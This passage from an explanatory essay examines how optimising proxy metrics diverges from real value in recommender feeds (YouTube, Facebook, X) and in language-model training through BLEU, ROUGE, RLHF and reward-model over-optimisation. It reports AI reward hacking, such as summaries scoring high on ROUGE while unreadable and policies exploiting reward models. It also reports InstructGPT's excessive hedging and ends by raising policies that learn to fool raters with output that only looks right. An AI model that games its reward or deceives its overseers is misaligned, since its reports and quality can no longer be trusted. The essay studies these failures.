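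Once the predicted survey answers are part of the reward, the survey is no longer an independent check on the recommender, just as NAEP would no longer be an independent check on Texas schools if the state paid teachers by their students' NAEP scores. YouTube sensibly keeps some answers out of the training data to test its predictions, but those answers come from the same question and the same minority of users who are willing to respond. A viewer can also give five stars to each of twelve videos and still regret spending the evening watching them.

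By 2024, the training reward and the evaluation metric overlapped almost completely. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that YouTube uses to rank candidate videos. Its main reward is satisfaction with what people watch, and its main evaluation metric is long-term cumulative satisfaction. Both are defined by citing the same section on the satisfaction metric in an earlier version of the reward-shaping paper. The first version of the system beat the old ranking formula by 0.21 percent, and a better model of how people scan a list added 0.66 percent over that.

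The system scores a video by its "lift", the future reward if the viewer clicks on it minus the future reward if the viewer leaves the list without clicking. Leaving has some value, since the viewer may go to the homepage and find something there. When Wu and colleagues set that value to zero in a test, the satisfaction credited to the page they were optimising rose by 0.2 percent, but the figure for the whole site fell by 0.46 percent because the system had been taking viewing from other pages. They could detect the mistake with a measure closely related to the reward because it covered the whole site.

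Two papers describe changes to YouTube that are not reinforcement learning but had to pass similar tests. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) corrects satisfaction predictions for how familiar a video's creator or genre is to the viewer. The share of viewing that went to novel material increased, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a short-video feed in which a source of suggestions can offer only videos from the past seven days. Views of such videos rose by 5.1 percent, as expected, but the 0.15 percent rise in satisfaction in one group of users (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27) is more informative.

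Satisfaction isn't YouTube's whole goal either. Goodrow notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that the company doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators assess such material, and YouTube uses models to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. These assessments can override clicks, watch time and survey answers.

### Longer experiments

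*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes another short-video platform that trains on questionnaire answers. A seven-day live test found gains in questionnaire satisfaction, watch time and time spent in the app. The paper treats the last two as a sign of "sustained user value", but people may need much longer than seven days to tire of something, or to learn that a site is worth coming back to.

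One answer is to lengthen the reward's horizon. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a change to YouTube's homepage ranker, which had scored videos partly by the immediate engagement it expected from them. The new version, based on a method called SlateQ, used expected engagement over a period of days. It estimated this by adding the engagement with the current video to the predicted value of the videos on the viewer's next homepage visit, weighted by how likely the viewer was to click on each. It discounted later visits according to the time that had passed. The network's design and inputs stayed the same as in the existing system, so the comparison isolates the effect of the longer horizon quite well. Over three weeks, viewers in the test group had sessions with more engagement time.

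The other answer is to run the experiment for longer. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, according to Goodrow. Google had studied this kind of delayed effect in its search advertising. Showing more ads raises revenue in the short term, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured that learning by showing two groups different ads for a long period, then showing both groups the same ads and comparing how often they clicked. Any remaining difference came from what people had learned. Google later cut the number of ads in mobile search by 50 percent, and the researchers estimated that users' positive response would raise revenue in the long run.

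In 2022, Facebook reported a similar reversal from a year-long test of sending people fewer notifications. Their visits fell at first but then recovered, and by the end of the year they were using the app more.

A company that had stopped either test early would have made the wrong choice even by its own commercial measure. In both cases, the longer test favoured the less intrusive product. But the measure after a year is still revenue or visits. A longer test keeps a company from mistaking a brief rise in use for a lasting one, but it doesn't show whether lasting use is good for the user. Someone who opens an app every day for years may value it highly or may be unable to stop, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

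That distinction was at issue in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026, in a case brought by a 20-year-old who had used YouTube since age six. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* reports that the plaintiff's lawyer pressed Goodrow about the company's old target of a billion viewing hours a day by 2016. Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. An increase in watch time, even over many years, is consistent with both accounts. Deciding between them requires measuring outcomes other than use, as researchers have done in experiments on social feeds.

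## Social feeds tested on what users say and how they fare

In January 2018 Facebook changed the purpose of its News Feed, the personalised list of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product managers to help users interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that the company would also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher up. Zuckerberg said research had linked passive viewing to worse wellbeing, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

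*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a less public motive found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook called its new score "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. None of the reported points depended on whether the comments were supportive or insulting.

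Facebook arranged the feed to maximize these interactions and used the same points to measure whether the change had succeeded. Tests in August 2018 showed that the fall in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Time spent had gone down, as Zuckerberg predicted, so the company had traded one kind of engagement for another. He had also promised that the remaining time would be more valuable, but when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for these surveys, so it is unclear how many users thought their feeds had improved.

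The change partly did what Zuckerberg wanted. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. The problems came from the weight given to comments and reshares. Company researchers wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and so had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. An ordinary A/B test would have missed this change in what publishers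 and parties posted, as it would have with YouTube's creators.

Facebook also came to judge any correction by its effect on MSI. In spring 2020 it gave civic and health posts less credit for the comments and shares they might get further down a chain of reshares, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Correcting a faulty score will usually lower that score, so this rule tended to block the corrections that were needed.

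Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This fairly answers the charge of dividing society, but it doesn't address what users said about their feeds. The company did revise the weights over time. By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and in 2021 Facebook began to give predicted comments and shares less influence on political posts.

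### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 Twitter (now X) users in the United States. In February 2023, they installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

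| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to a political out-group in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |

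Overall, engagement ranking served users slightly better than a chronological feed. For political tweets it served them worse, and the political tweets it selected were much angrier. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so by that measure the algorithm was a success.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of the same twenty or so, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. This comparison is less independent than the main one because each person's answers in a single survey were used both to select the tweets and to judge them. Someone who enjoys a tweet will probably say both that they want more like it and that it made them happy. The results were similar when GPT-4,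 a language model, judged the content of the tweets instead, but this supports only the finding about hostility, since GPT-4 couldn't judge how happy readers felt.

The third feed reduced partisanship and hostility almost entirely by removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those with the engagement feed. So asking people what they want gave them a more pleasant feed, but possibly a more one-sided one. Milli and colleagues could reduce this problem by using hostility to break ties between tweets that a user wanted equally, though their pool of twenty tweets was far smaller than what Twitter can choose from. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

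In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model detected in posts. The accounts people followed tended to express the users' own values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote ones that went against the users' values (−0.15). This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the mismatch remained for Democrats, but for Republicans the promoted posts matched their values very slightly.

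People's likes and reposts mostly agreed with their values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, presumably because people often reply to things they object to. Yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which is close to Facebook's 30 points for a comment and one for a like. If arguing with a post brings more posts of the same kind, the feed will move away from its user's values. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that mechanism experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people. Still, their results are a reason to treat likes and replies separately, since a like may be quite a good proxy for approval even when a reply is a poor one.

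### Three months with a different feed

To find out what a feed does to people over time, researchers have to change the feed and wait. A survey about twenty tweets can't show this. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, on several such experiments. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram got a feed with the newest posts first for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm.

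People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time per day on the platforms than people with the usual feed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the usual feed spent 73 percent more time per day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

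On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced posts with uncivil content by 43 percent but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69 percent, from a starting level of 2.6 percent of the feed. Facebook's default ranking also included measures against false content, which a purely chronological feed drops, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The Tech Policy Press commentary *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* concludes that the chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, since people saw more untrustworthy content, liked their content less and spent less time on the platform. The increase in untrustworthy content is a good argument for that conclusion, but the fall in time spent is a much weaker one because it assumes that more time is better, which is the point in dispute.

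None of this had a significant effect on how strongly people disagreed about political issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics. Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which had worried Facebook's researchers in the MSI memos. Political news in the feed fell by more than half and untrustworthy content by 31 percent, but polarisation didn't change significantly. Reliable news also travels by reshares, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. The other experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut people's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. Iyer reports no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

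These null results count against the idea that changing the feed for a few months will make people less polarised. They are weaker evidence on whether the feed had polarised people in the first place. Three months may be too short, and participants' friends still had the usual algorithm, which affected what those friends saw and passed on. Publishers and parties also had the same incentives to post attacks.

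*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In summer 2023 the researchers paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

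Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching it off had no significant effect on either. The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them, so they still saw those posts after going back to a chronological feed. (The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.) Studies that only switch an algorithm off, like Meta's, could therefore miss an effect that has already happened.

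The conservative shift was a substantial effect that users hadn't asked for and that engagement figures don't measure, though it is not in itself a harm and some users would welcome it. X's algorithm made the platform more engaging, but switching it on or off did not significantly change people's party loyalties, their dislike of the other party or their wellbeing.

A more targeted change did affect hostility. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign, without the company's help. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt less negative towards their political opponents. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. At least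 in that case, a platform could have improved something users care about without reducing engagement.

### Paying people to leave

Comparing two feeds doesn't show whether people would be better off with neither. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The rest got $25 for staying off for only the first week. Afterwards, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

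Leaving Facebook improved the combined measure by 0.060 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile, and is about 22 percent of the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016) but not after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they found a larger Instagram effect, 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24, but that result needs confirming.

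The experiment tested whole platforms, including friends and advertisements, so it provides little evidence about the ranking score in particular. It also didn't compare social media with life offline, because people who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Instagram moved all of it. The sample excluded people who would have demanded more than $25 a week to leave, who presumably value the platform most.

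Even so, the results are awkward for anyone who treats time as a measure of benefit. Members of the Facebook control group whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 51 minutes a day on its app. If those minutes were a good guide to how much the platform improved people's lives, taking them away should have made people feel worse, and on average they felt slightly better. (People can get things from Facebook that don't show up in their mood, such as news or contact with a distant cousin.)

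### Why more use can come with less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that sincerely wants to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment may differ from what they want on reflection.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a user opens an app that has ten good posts, each worth one unit more than whatever else the user might be doing. The posts after that are dull, and each is worth one unit less than the alternative. After every post, there is a probability p that the user continues to another on impulse. The expected number of dull posts the user views is then p / (1 − p).

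| p | Posts viewed per visit | Value of a visit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

As the app becomes harder to put down, people use it more but get less value from it. At p = 0.95, a user who can foresee how the visit will go is better off not opening the app, and deletes it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which engagement climbs steadily until people suddenly go "cold turkey". A platform that tracks only engagement will see only improvement until then.

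More use can also mean more value. Suppose p stays at 0.8 and the platform finds five more good posts. The user now views 19 posts and the visit is worth 11. With ten good posts and p = 0.9, the user also views 19 posts, but the visit is worth only 1. The platform therefore can't tell from the number of posts viewed which kind of improvement it has made.

Defenders of engagement reply that people who keep coming back reveal a preference. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, since survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. The argument is stronger for repeated use than for a single click, because someone who has opened an app every day for years knows what it is like and has had many chances to delete it. An employee in one of Facebook's training videos similarly said that people would probably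 leave the app if it was bad for them.

Part of this holds in the model. A user who returns when p = 0.9 is still better off with the app than without it. But the same user also returned when p = 0.5, and each visit was then worth nine times as much. Returning therefore shows that a visit has some value, but not that the latest increase in use has raised that value. Even this inference assumes that people open the app deliberately. In the deactivation experiment, 15 to 20 percent of the people who would lose $150 by logging in still used the platform on a typical day. They may have valued using it at more than $150, or been unable to resist.

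*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports on an eight-hour workshop where 18 people, including representatives of seven major platforms, debated what they had learned from signals other than engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, the group agreed that many platforms, including YouTube, already rank partly by predicted survey answers, and that using such answers can improve retention, the share of users who stay. These are insiders' opinions, and outsiders can't easily check them against the underlying experiments. Survey answers are scarce, so engagement still dominates most rankings.

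If the insiders are right, the revealed-preference argument partly supports the critics, because people are more likely to stay with feeds that take account of what they say. The model offers one possible reason. Lowering p from 0.95 to 0.8 halves the number of posts viewed per visit but gives the user a reason to come back. The results of a short experiment that counts posts or minutes would count against that change, much as those of a short test would have counted against Facebook's cut in notifications.

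## Text models: from word-overlap scores to reward models

Developers of translation and summarisation programs had no record of clicks or time spent to train on, as social platforms do, so they counted the words a program's text shared with one a person had written for the same input. Later, OpenAI and others replaced word overlap with reward models trained on people's preferences, which gave a much better reward. But models trained to maximise that reward could over-optimise it too, and the people whose preferences the reward models learned from can also be wrong.

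### Word overlap

The standard scores are BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both compare the program's output with a reference text written by a person and count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) they share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs, while ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried word overlap as a reward in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They first trained a translation program to imitate human translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a similar score, GLEU, as the reward. To calculate it, they listed every run of one to four words in the output and in the reference, worked out the matching runs as a share of each list, and took the smaller share.

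Suppose the reference is "The bank raised its rates on Monday", whose seven words form 22 such runs. "The bank cut its rates on Monday" matches 13 of them and scores 0.59, although it has the opposite meaning. "On Monday the bank increased interest rates" is a good translation, but it matches only seven and scores 0.32. Many such errors average out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU can still separate a much better system from a worse one. But a model trained on BLEU can learn any wording that raises the overlap, whether or not it improves the translation.

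The evaluation used BLEU on new sentences, so it shared most of the reward's errors. In English-to-French translation, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an eight-model ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after, compared with 4.82 for human translations.

The team suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that the BLEU gain might be too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU might not match quality as people see it. An older system in the same test scored 3.35 BLEU points below the new one before reinforcement learning, and 0.59 points below it on the raters' scale. If that ratio roughly held, the 0.81-point BLEU gain from reinforcement learning should have raised the raters' score by about 0.14. The test may not have been precise enough to rule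 out a gain of that size, but it showed no sign of one. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

The failure was clearer in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a program that summarises news articles. One learned to predict the next word of human summaries, one used ROUGE-L as its reward, and one combined both. For each article, the reinforcement-learning method compared a randomly sampled summary with the program's default one, and made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher on ROUGE-L. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which version had written it.

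| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The program trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race trails off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation program's summary of the same article scored 41.58. Checking ROUGE-2, a related score, would not have revealed the problem, because the reward-trained program also scored higher than the imitation program on that measure.

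Adding the imitation objective restored the readability that the reward did not measure, and the combined program did better than imitation alone on every measure in the table. Word overlap could therefore still be useful in training. Google's program also kept some imitation in its objective, which may be why its human ratings stayed level instead of falling. In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues present the reward-only program's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and the combined program's favourable human ratings as though both belonged to one model. Other researchers noticed the difference, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) omits the reward-only scores from its comparison because that program's summaries were hard to read.

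### Learning the reward from comparisons

If people's opinions were the better test, it made sense to train models on them. Having people score every output during training would be far too slow, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Paid labellers read a post x and two summaries, and chose the better one. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and its training minimises the loss

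−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the summary the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make such losses smaller. Only differences matter, so the researchers set the zero point afterwards by giving the human-written summaries an average score of 0.

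The policy then learned to write summaries with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model it started from:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the penalty is the KL divergence between π and π₀.

A comparison records which summary the labeller preferred but not why, so the reason has to be inferred in training. The reward model was quite reliable on meaning. When the roles of people in a summary were swapped, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. It was less reliable on length. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

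Stiennon and colleagues justified the method with win rates from labellers, not from the reward model. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation model ten times as large. The policies wrote longer summaries, which labellers might have liked for their length alone. Correcting for length lowered the best policy's win rate by about five points, to around 65 percent.

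Labellers can expose a reward model's mistakes in predicting their preferences, such as scoring long summaries too highly, but not mistakes in the preferences themselves. The second kind of mistake affected an earlier OpenAI project, whose labellers gave high ratings to summaries that its researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely and checked their choices against the researchers' own. The two groups agreed 77 percent of the time on one set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This was a real improvement, though it makes the researchers' taste the final standard.

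ROUGE also became worse at predicting which summaries labellers preferred. It matched their preferences about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50 percent of the time, the level of chance, on pairs from the new policy. Reward models still matched them 62 percent of the time. ROUGE would therefore have been little help in judging whether further training was improving the summaries.

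### What InstructGPT's tests shared with its reward

OpenAI next applied the method to instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked other answers, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs for the same loss function.

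The same team of contractors did the main evaluation, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The paper also reports several tests that were less closely related to the reward.

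| Test | Result for InstructGPT | Overlap with the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences of the training labellers | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time | Same people, same kind of judgement |
| Preferences of held-out labellers | Preferred at about the same rate | Different people, same kind of judgement |
| Invented information in tasks with a supplied text | 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3 | Labellers, but asked a factual question |
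| TruthfulQA | Small but significant gain for most sizes | Human ratings, but with questions from outside |
| Public language benchmarks | Losses on several, later reduced | Little, since the answers were already fixed |

The held-out labellers had produced no training data. OpenAI recruited them through the same vendors but without the screening test that the main team had passed. Their agreement is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of people in the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time, so most of what they had learned applied to new people. But both tests check only whether people share preferences, so neither could reveal a bias common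 to most people, such as a liking for confident prose.

The researchers separated the reward from the evaluation measure in one other way. They told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training data collection, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. A model that had learned only to be obliging should have done worse under the new instructions.

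The factual tests are less closely tied to the reward. When a model summarises a supplied document, for example, a labeller can check for claims that aren't in the document, whether or not they like the summary. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. But the results section calls the gains in human evaluations "small but significant", and the smallest model did slightly worse than GPT-3. According to the acknowledgements, TruthfulQA's automatic scores had overstated the improvement. The claim that InstructGPT was more truthful holds up, but more careful measurement showed a smaller improvement.

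RLHF made the model worse on several of the public benchmarks, which included reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the process reversed much of the decline. Ouyang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks don't reflect what customers want, since question answering and classification made up only about 18 percent of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. That is a fair reason to give the benchmarks less weight in judging the product, but without them the researchers would not have noticed the decline.

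InstructGPT also shows how an instruction to labellers can lead to a fault in the model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers evaluating the model under the same instruction might well reward the hedging again.

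The paper's framing claim is unusually modest. It says that the method aligned a model with a particular group of labellers, who followed the researchers' instructions and saw prompts from OpenAI's customers. It does not claim that the labellers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. It mentions a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

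### Over-optimisation curves

A developer can't tell from one good training run how much further to optimise. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, each with a different drift penalty, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with the human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

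Mapping this effect in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

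They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with α and β fitted separately for each method. The first formula gives a curve that climbs, peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). In both cases the proxy's own score continued to rise after the gold score had begun to fall.

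The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to old data. Best-of-n also shifts outputs fairly little from those of the original model. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises it only from about 6 to 10. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the last and can move much further from the original model.

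Gao, Schulman and Hilton link the two coefficients to different kinds of failure. Lucky errors make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. But as in the model of 16 answers, independent, normally distributed errors would never make the gold score fall. The researchers attribute the fall, and so most of β, to policies producing text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A drift penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score for the same amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

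The researchers treated the gold model's scores as the true measure of answer quality, although the gold model made its own errors in scoring answers. A policy that exploited those errors would count as a success. The curves therefore measure the gap between a reward model and the gold model that labelled its data, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton state this as the main limitation of their work.

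The experiments date from 2022 and used versions of GPT-3, but researchers still study the same effect with newer models. In one case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

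√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing harm. More data helps, but slowly. If data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the possible gain by only about 12 percent, constants aside.

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. A developer can reliably pick out good answers only among those that appear in the comparisons, and the best of many draws improves very slowly as more are added. The model drastically simplifies language, but the law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments. The law gives developers a reason to collect fresh comparisons before training for longer, although, like the earlier curves, it relies on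 the gold model's scores to measure quality.

### Choosing a reward model

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy, the share of existing human comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred. Measuring accuracy takes little compute because it requires no policy training. But the comparisons contain ordinary answers, so accuracy doesn't measure how well the model scores the unusual answers that policy training produces.

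*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, correlated only weakly with the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. This fits with the argument in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that it matters which answers a reward model gets wrong. Suppose, for example, that two reward models each rank about 90 percent of pairs correctly. One makes its mistakes at random between answers of nearly equal quality, while the other is wrong whenever the worse answer contains an apology. A policy trained on the second will soon learn to add apologies to its answers.

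Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to build a benchmark that predicts the result of training. It tests reward models on human preferences and on questions with checkable answers, using 12 measures in 12 domains. To see which measures were useful, the researchers trained language models against reward models and had the public compare the results on a large crowdsourcing platform. Prentice asked for much the same check on a medical surrogate. The benchmark may likewise need checking again when training methods change. Frick and colleagues, however, used human preference as the true outcome.

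### Can training fool the raters?

A rater can quickly compare a 40-word summary with a short Reddit post. Checking a long program, or an answer about a long story, takes much more work. If raters can't do that work in the time they have, they may approve whatever looks right, and a policy trained on their approval could learn to produce output that looks right whether or not it is.

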